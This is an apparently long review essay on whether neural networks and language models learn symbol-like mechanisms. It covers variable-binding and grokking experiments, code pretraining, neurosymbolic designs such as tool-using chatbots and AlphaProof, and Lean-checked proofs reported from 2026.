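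### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

The ABA task requires a network to look up a role once. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs that require up to four lookups in a row. A shortened example is:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line asks for the value of z. The answer is 8, because z leads to q, q to b, and b to 8. The real programs had 17 lines and included other chains as distractions. The network went through three phases:

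1. For the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of a program.
3. After about step 14,000, accuracy began to rise again, and it eventually passed 99.9% on new programs, wherever the answer was and however long the chain.

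To see how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on a copy of each program with a different starting number, then inserted vectors from that run into the run on the original program. In the example above, the inserted number takes effect first at "8", then in later layers at the "b" in "q = b", the "q" in "z = q", and finally the question. Attention heads pass the value along the chain, and one head handles both the second and third lookups, as a program might call the same procedure twice.

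Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as addressable memory, like a computer's. In this network, the vector at the end of a line holds a variable's name in one set of dimensions and a number in another. Swapping only the number dimensions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name dimensions did so 87% of the time. The signal was weaker at the later links of the longest chains, so their explanation is less complete there.

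The network never dropped its early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the network still moves the number straight to the final position in its first layers, and the chain-following mechanism takes over only when the shortcut would fail. Someone who examined only programs with the answer on the first line could conclude that the network has no variables, even though it can follow a chain.

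### Grokking

Grokking is a late switch from a memorized or shortcut solution to a general one. Alethea Power and colleagues reported the original examples in 2022. In these, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then starts getting them right. The network that adds modulo 113 shows this pattern.

Li and Webb found a version of grokking that accuracy alone would not reveal. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, their networks reached 95% accuracy on new prompts while the flip rate was still close to zero. The flip rate rose sharply only much later, when accuracy had almost no room left to improve. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. A network with half a million parameters instead of 86 million already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest it was too small for the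 shortcut. This result fits *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which treats grokking in general as a competition between the time a network takes to memorize and the time it takes to generalize.

Long training doesn't guarantee the switch to a general solution. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer that got about 98% of familiar sums right but 0% on a combination of digits left out of its training, even after prolonged training. A network that does learn a general solution may also keep its old one, as the network that follows assignments did with its shortcut.

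### From small networks to language models

It is less clear what grokking would mean for a language model, which learns thousands of things at once from text it mostly sees only once or a few times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found separate delays between memorizing and generalizing for different groups of training data and their matching tests, with no single moment when a model switched from one to the other.

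Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for such delays in grammar. They trained small models on web text and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For five types of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on sentences whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text than on sentences whose key phrase had not. A sixth type showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis. The delay may reflect word frequency rather than a switch from memory to rules, because phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier.

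Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a better link between small and large models in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained 163-million-parameter models on web text mixed with comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. At first, the models chose the country whose name they had seen more often. Next they favoured whichever name came first, or whichever came last. Finally, their answers followed the countries' true sizes. When comparisons made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never reached the correct answers. At 1%, they skipped the stage of choosing by position. When all countries occurred about equally often, they learned the right answers sooner.

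The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of openly documented language models trained without these added comparisons. The versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area, while those with 1 and 7 billion kept choosing by position. This is good evidence that a small experiment can predict the order in which a large model picks up strategies. The evidence that the data cause this order comes only from the small models in the experiment. Answers that match the true sizes might come from remembered comparisons rather than a general procedure.

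Model size also had opposite effects in the two experiments. Only the larger OLMo-2 models learned their task, but on the ABA task only the tiny network avoided the shortcut. One likely reason is that a large network can easily memorize 50 tokens and two rules, whereas learning the areas of 200 countries from ordinary text takes a lot of capacity. Findings about size from a toy task therefore may not hold for language models.

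### Code and keeping track of things

Computer code seems a promising source of symbol-like mechanisms, because programs are full of names whose values change. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared several models with versions that had received further training on code. In the test, a model is given the contents of seven boxes and up to 12 instructions such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2", and has to state what each box contains.

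The code versions of DeepSeek 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B did clearly better than their base models on boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B, and further training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. However, Code Llama had trained on 500 billion extra tokens and DeepSeek's code model on 2 trillion, and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text, so some of the benefit may come from more training of any kind.

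Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, removed this problem by training models from scratch on the same total amount of data with different shares of code. They tested new combinations of familiar parts rather than the tracking of objects. More code helped models translate sentences into logical formulas. On new sentence structures in a simplified version of COGS, the fitted trend rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. Arithmetic also improved until code made up 40–50% of the data. But more code made models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same. That task also requires systematic recombination, but its output is English, so code doesn't seem to give models a general ability to handle symbols.

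Models may not need much training on code to keep track of objects in ordinary stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models and people on short stories. In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. A model with 410 million parameters, trained mostly on ordinary text, was about as accurate as people, who chose the right place 79% of the time. Replacing the objects' names with invented words such as "pothlard" had little effect on the models' accuracy.

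The small models only had to prefer the right continuation of a story to a wrong one. In some stories, both simple and complex, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place not mentioned before, so a model could choose correctly just by favouring repeated words. In others, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the object has already left, so this shortcut doesn't work. The training data included some code, and Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they can't tell whether tracking would develop without any. But their results suggest that the box test, which reads rather like a program, overstates how much code a model needs.

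### Innate and learned symbols

The network that follows assignments learned to use variables, though nobody built them in. That is strong evidence against the idea that a network must start with symbols in order to have them. Browning and LeCun attributed this idea to Marcus, but he says that symbol manipulation could be learned. The remaining dispute is about how much a learner has to start with if it gets only the evidence that a child gets.

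Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words. Language models train on trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as much, and are much less capable when they train on amounts like a child's. Nativists, who think that important parts of the mind are innate, can also argue from the experiments on data diversity. Networks tend to take a shortcut if their data allow one. Nobody designs a child's experience to rule shortcuts out, so on this argument something in the child must favour the general rule. Marcus's finding that seven-month-olds learn patterns like ABA fits this argument.

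Children might start with biases rather than symbols, though. Babies seem to have a bias toward tracking objects, for example, and such a bias could make rules easier to learn without containing any. The transformer's advantage over the perceptron is similar. Attention compares tokens with one another, and the transformer learned the ABA task in half as many steps, but its designers gave it no representation of A or B. Griffiths and colleagues add that training itself can give a network biases toward rule-like generalization, which then help it learn new tasks from a few examples. A model might therefore learn from its data some of the biases that a child gets from evolution.

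The training data are also a problem for the opposite view. People who use grammar, arithmetic and programming languages wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and computer programs generated the ABA prompts and the chains of assignments. These experiments show that networks can recover rules from data that rules produced, but not that symbols would emerge from raw experience of the world. Researchers have begun to train networks on child-sized amounts of language and on first-person video, but according to Griffiths and colleagues, these networks don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. If one of them developed a code for roles that didn't depend on specific tokens, as the ABA networks did, the case for innate symbols would be much weaker.

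## Language models combined with programs and proof checkers

The networks in the training experiments had to develop any symbol-like mechanisms themselves. Companies that sell language models have the easier option of connecting the model to software that already manipulates symbols, such as a Python interpreter. Gary Marcus thinks the success of such systems vindicates the symbolic tradition. Whether he is right depends on which part of the system is responsible for that success.

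### Which component is in charge

In *The Third AI Summer* (2022), the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorts neurosymbolic systems into six types:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A language model on its own |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo |
| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | A program that answers questions about a photograph |
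| A symbolic program produces a network's training data | A network trained on equations that algebra software solved |
| Symbolic rules shape the network itself | Logic tensor networks |
| A network calls a symbolic program | A chatbot that runs Python |

In Kautz's notation, Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a neural network, and the part outside the brackets controls the system. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat a Go grandmaster, works this way. It searches a tree of possible moves. The full tree has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, according to Scientific American, which is far too many to search, so a network predicts which moves are promising and the search concentrates on those.

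A chatbot that runs Python reverses the arrangement, so it is Neuro[Symbolic]. If someone asks for the sum of all primes below 10,000, the model writes a short program, the interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result as more tokens. Kautz's research now centres on this type. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes it as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

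Logic tensor networks have no separate program to call. They give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and training rewards the network for satisfying logical rules. If *a* is the truth value of "this is a cat" and *b* that of "this is an animal", one common formula for the truth of "if it is a cat, it is an animal" is

$$1-a+ab$$

If the network assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.6 to "animal", the rule's truth value is 0.64. Training can bring it closer to 1 by raising "animal", as the designer intended, but also by lowering "cat". Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may not obey the rules after training and may learn something other than what its designers intended.

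The computer scientist Jiayuan Mao used a network to recognize objects and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Mao in Scientific American, a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many. This is good evidence that symbolic parts can save data when the rules are already known. But we can't infer much from it about a chatbot with a Python interpreter, because the chatbot has already learned from trillions of tokens.

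Researchers disagree about which systems count as "neurosymbolic", so the label alone does little to settle whether a system revives symbolic AI. Kautz applies it even to a language model with no tools, whereas d'Avila Garcez says that having symbols at the input and output is not enough to qualify.

### o3 and Grok 4

*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argues that the leading companies have adopted the neurosymbolic approach without admitting it. GPT-2 was a pure language model, but OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 can call a Python interpreter, which is a symbolic system. The AI researcher François Chollet calls this combination obviously neurosymbolic. Marcus also counts other features of recent models, such as trying several solutions and combining the results, as borrowings from symbolic AI.

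Marcus's main evidence is that models do better with tools. He relies on charts from the launch of Grok 4, especially those for a mathematics competition and for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from more than 100 disciplines. The scores below come from Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* and, for o3 with tools, OpenAI (2025). AIME and HMMT are American school mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming.

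| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Grok 4 | 91.7% | 98.4% |
| AIME 2025 | o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | Grok 4 | 90.0% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Grok 4 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

The largest gain is the hardest to interpret, because the tools for Humanity's Last Exam included web search as well as Python. A model that looks up a fact about classical literature isn't manipulating symbols in the sense relevant to Marcus's argument. The published scores don't separate the effects of the two tools. A version called Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on each question, reached 44.4%. Marcus would attribute part of that gain to symbolic techniques too, since a program has to coordinate the copies.

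The mathematics scores have a different problem. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* advises readers to disregard AIME and HMMT scores with Python, because the organizers designed the problems for people working by hand. One AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*), each at most 3⁶, make *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ a multiple of 3⁷. A short program can check all 729³ triples, or about 387 million. Without a program, a solver has to work out how cubes behave when divided by powers of 3, and no model that Epoch AI considered had managed this. Python therefore replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores its models achieved using Python with scores achieved without it.

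These numbers show that an interpreter is useful, but they are weak evidence that language models need one to reason.

Marcus also says that companies build the ability to use tools into their systems rather than letting the models learn it, which is only partly right. The interpreter is built in, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to decide when and how to use its tools, and xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes similar training.

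Marcus claims less about the future than the title suggests. He is "not at all convinced" that the industry has found the right way to combine networks with symbols, and he notes that the model still writes the code and can get it badly wrong on unfamiliar problems. He thinks a neurosymbolic design is probably necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient.

### Claude Code

In 2026 Marcus described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the biggest advance since the language model. Its source code had leaked, and *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a central component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep. Marcus thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it instantly. Marcus (2026) later counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication" of what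 he had said since 2001.

The number of branches is weak evidence that a program is symbolic AI, though, because nearly all software, including web browsers, consists of conditions and loops. The purpose of the branches matters more. The symbolic programs of the 1970s contained knowledge of their subject. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed infections using hundreds of rules about bacteria and symptoms. In a typical coding agent, the surrounding program sends text to the model, checks the output for a tool call, runs the tool if the user allows it, adds the result to the text and repeats. The model locates the bug and produces the fix. If Claude Code works like this, most of its knowledge of programming is in the network.

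The symbolic parts still help. A compiler rejects a program with a type error every time, and a test suite reveals mistakes that the model would have missed. But Marcus claims that Claude Code is better *because* it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. Supporting that claim would require running the same model inside a much simpler program, and a weaker model inside Claude Code's existing program, to see which change reduces performance more. Marcus doesn't cite such a comparison.

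These systems also don't match the theory they are supposed to vindicate. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that a mind needs operations over variables, structured representations and separate records for individuals. A Python interpreter has variables, but it doesn't give the network any. The attention heads in Llama that seem to represent the A and B of an ABA pattern are more relevant to that theory than anything in Claude Code's source code.

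### Translating problems for a solver

Belle and Marcus survey a wider range of designs and make a more careful case. They argue that neural networks struggle with structured reasoning, need too much data, can't easily absorb expert knowledge and offer no guarantees. A symbolic solver can make up for some of these weaknesses. In Logic-LM, for example, a language model translates a problem from English into logical formulas, and a solver computes what follows from them.

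A solver guarantees that its conclusions follow from the formulas it is given, but not that those formulas are a correct translation of the question. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's logical language: had someone touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date? Scientific American reports that the result looked right at first, but one of its statements implied that the date was touching the blue object. A solver would have reasoned validly from that mistake. Current models translate far better than GPT-3, but a solver still can't check whether a formula matches what the user meant. Belle and Marcus accept that models with tools have shown mixed results, partly because the models lacked the common sense to set up word problems.

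Belle and Marcus go further and suggest that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. They point out that logical reasoning should still work when names are changed, and that language models often fail on slight variations of familiar problems. But GPT-5.4 scores almost perfectly on analogies in a shuffled alphabet, which shows that such failures can become much rarer without a separate solver. Belle and Marcus's case is stronger where even rare errors do serious harm, because a solver, unlike a language model, never takes an invalid step.

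### Learning, hand-built knowledge and tools

A common reply to Marcus is that deep learning never required anyone to object to a network using Python. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* jokes that if giving models an interpreter is a win for Marcus, the AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. The reply is fair as a point about the method, since the connectionists of 1986 already expected networks to use external symbols. But some leading figures were hostile to hybrids. Marcus recalls that in 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared building them to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

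Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One possible reason is that backpropagation has to know how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and programs don't respond smoothly to small changes. Altering one character of a Python program may do nothing, or it may make the program crash. Reinforcement learning gets around this. Suppose that a model with weights *θ* writes a text *y* with probability *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*), and that running the code in the text leads to a reward *R*(*y*). Then

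$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to increase the average reward. The right side requires derivatives of the model's probabilities but not of the interpreter, which only has to run. So this difficulty doesn't prevent a model from learning to use tools. It remains for anyone who wants exact logical rules inside the network, which is why logic tensor networks use graded truth values.

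Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more generally to building human knowledge into AI systems. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers keep trying to do this and that general methods that use more computing power keep overtaking those systems. In 2025 he told Nature that the lesson still applies, and so "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

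A symbolic system does not have to be built from hand-coded knowledge of the world. Cyc is, but a Python interpreter contains no theory of medicine or human behaviour, and a language model can use it for almost anything. Sutton's essay names two general methods that benefit from more computing power, learning and search. One of its examples is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. Searching a tree of legal moves is a classic symbolic technique, and Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines it with a neural network. Sutton's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt projects like Cyc, but a much weaker reason to doubt giving language models symbolic tools.

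Some researchers do not think the argument is worth having. In the same Nature article, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls herself "a magpie" who will use anything that makes her robots better.

Andrew Lampinen's essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* likens a language model's formal tools to a mathematician's. Lampinen accepts that tools help but denies that this supports a symbolic theory of intelligence. He argues that a mathematician's skill lies in sensing which of countless valid steps are worth taking, while formal rules determine only which steps are valid.

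### The Mathematical Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because its proofs can in principle be written entirely in symbols. Lean is a programming language for doing so. Here is a very small theorem and its proof:

```
theorem swap_eq (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := h.symm
```

The part before ":=" states that if *a* and *b* are natural numbers and *a* = *b*, then *b* = *a*. The name *h* refers to the assumption that *a* = *b*, and "h.symm" reverses it. If the proof were just "h", Lean would reject it, because *h* gives *a* = *b* and the theorem requires *b* = *a*. Lean applies the same kind of check to every step of a proof, however long.

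In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof used the proof checker Lean. Its network suggested steps, Lean rejected invalid ones, and a search program explored the rest. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggests additions to a geometric diagram, with a program that derives everything it can from the diagram. For example, suppose that a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the deduction program gets stuck, the language model can suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The program can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

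Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver medal. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, took this as a sign that AI was heading toward neurosymbolic systems and predicted that generative AI in its existing form would soon fail. A year later, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, a gold medal, by reasoning in ordinary language. They read the problems in English, whereas people had to translate the 2024 problems into Lean by hand. Lampinen concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure made the systems more general and more successful.

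This is strong evidence that a language model doesn't need a proof checker to write difficult proofs. It is weaker evidence that Lean had limited the earlier systems, because the 2025 systems used newer underlying models and faced different problems. Epoch AI notes that, by expert ratings, the first five problems in 2025 were unusually easy. Both problems that the 2024 systems failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, which is often awkward to express in Lean. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same problems with and without Lean.

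It is also unclear whether the 2025 results came from networks alone. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported the same score from a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only prompts and "scaffolding", which is software that calls the model repeatedly and passes its outputs along. That software is symbolic under Marcus's broad definition but not under Lampinen's, because it contains no mathematics.

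Even if no software was involved, the gold medals don't show that the networks work without symbols. Ordinary language is made of symbols, and a network that writes proofs in English might bind variables internally much as Llama does with random tokens. Lampinen's argument is convincing about external tools, but showing that the intelligence using them isn't symbolic requires evidence from inside the model.

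### Proofs from 2026

In 2026 language models began to settle well-known open problems, and the division of labour between network and checker varied a great deal.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check but hard to find. The conjecture says that if a map is defined by polynomials and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. To confirm a counterexample, one computes the determinant and finds two points that the map sends to the same place. Algebra software can do that quickly, and the formula was short enough to fit in a tweet. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Lampinen quotes, thought the counterexample "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The system that found it was a general-purpose language model.

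In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof, found that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check.

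For those papers, a checker can confirm the result without anyone having to trust the model. For the other 55%, roughly 400 papers, the network wrote an argument that people have to read. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error. Lean would catch a sign error in a proof step but not in the theorem's statement, because a wrong sign there just produces a different theorem. So the checker mainly affects how much confidence the results deserve. Automated checking is more valuable when a model can write hundreds of papers at once, because human referees can't keep up.

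In November, Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but has said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too.

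Lean was indispensable here, unlike at the 2025 Olympiad, because nobody could have refereed 17 million lines in a day, or probably in a lifetime. People still had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job than reading the proof. Lean's error messages probably also helped Claude write the proof, since almost nobody produces long formal proofs without them.

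But Lean could not have found the proof by itself. If each line of the short version offered just two plausible choices, there would be 2<sup>76,000</sup> candidate proofs, or about 10<sup>22,878</sup>. A checker can determine whether any one of them is correct, but it gives almost no help in choosing which to try, so Claude and Alpöge made those choices. This fits Lampinen's picture of mathematical skill quite well. It also fits Marcus's view that the most trustworthy systems combine a network with symbolic software. The two views are compatible because Marcus's is about what makes a good system, while Lampinen's is about where the system's ideas come from.

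### Written reasoning as a symbol system

Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, even without access to other software. *Converging Paradigms* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a meeting of the two traditions, because dividing a task into discrete, logical steps is a principle of symbolic AI. Like symbols, the written tokens are discrete and stay the same, and the model can refer back to them. But only the model itself enforces the rules in its written reasoning, whereas an interpreter enforces the rules of an external program.

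If the written steps work as symbols, their content should affect the answer. Someone doing long multiplication on paper will get the wrong answer if their working is swapped for lines from another problem. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested something similar in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A\* would explore it, and the correct path. A\* repeatedly picks the most promising square it has reached, judged by the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left, and adds that square's neighbours to its list of squares to explore. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program could check every step the models wrote.

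Models trained with these records found far more correct paths than models trained on the solutions alone. But they often reached a correct path after writing an invalid record, one that A\* could not have produced for that maze. The researchers then trained new models on examples that paired each maze and its correct path with a record from a different maze. These models did about as well as the ones trained on the right records, and sometimes better, including on some kinds of maze absent from their training.

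The mismatched records described the wrong maze, so they can't have helped by describing the search. They may have helped by giving the network more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answered. Whatever the explanation, this is good evidence that written steps can improve a model's answers even when they don't function as the symbols they appear to be.

These results don't show that the steps never work as symbols. A model trained on irrelevant records is likely to learn to ignore their content. The invalid records from the normally trained models are stronger evidence, but a record can break the rules of A\* in one place and still contain useful information elsewhere. These were also small networks that imitated a single algorithm, whereas developers train today's reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. In Dalton's experiments on addition, by contrast, the answers of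 one such model, Olmo, seemed to depend on the carries it had written down. Written reasoning is probably a working symbol system in some tasks and little more than extra computing time in others, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The best-known survey on these questions comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers prepared a report on 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed the wider community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. Over 60% thought a system with human-like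 reasoning would need to be at least 50% symbolic.

These are opinions, and the second question is hard to answer precisely because it isn't obvious what it would mean for a system to be 50% symbolic. Claude Code might be almost entirely symbolic if measured by lines of code and almost entirely neural if measured by computation. The first question is clearer, but it isn't about symbols. Someone could doubt that scaling would be enough and expect the missing ingredient to be a new kind of neural network. Scientific American describes the survey question as being about whether neural networks alone would suffice, which is a different question.

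AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, so the people who build the largest models were probably a small minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only 36% answered the questions in one chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, so a percentage for any one topic may reflect far fewer than 475 people. They all answered before language models won gold at the Olympiad, which may have changed some minds.
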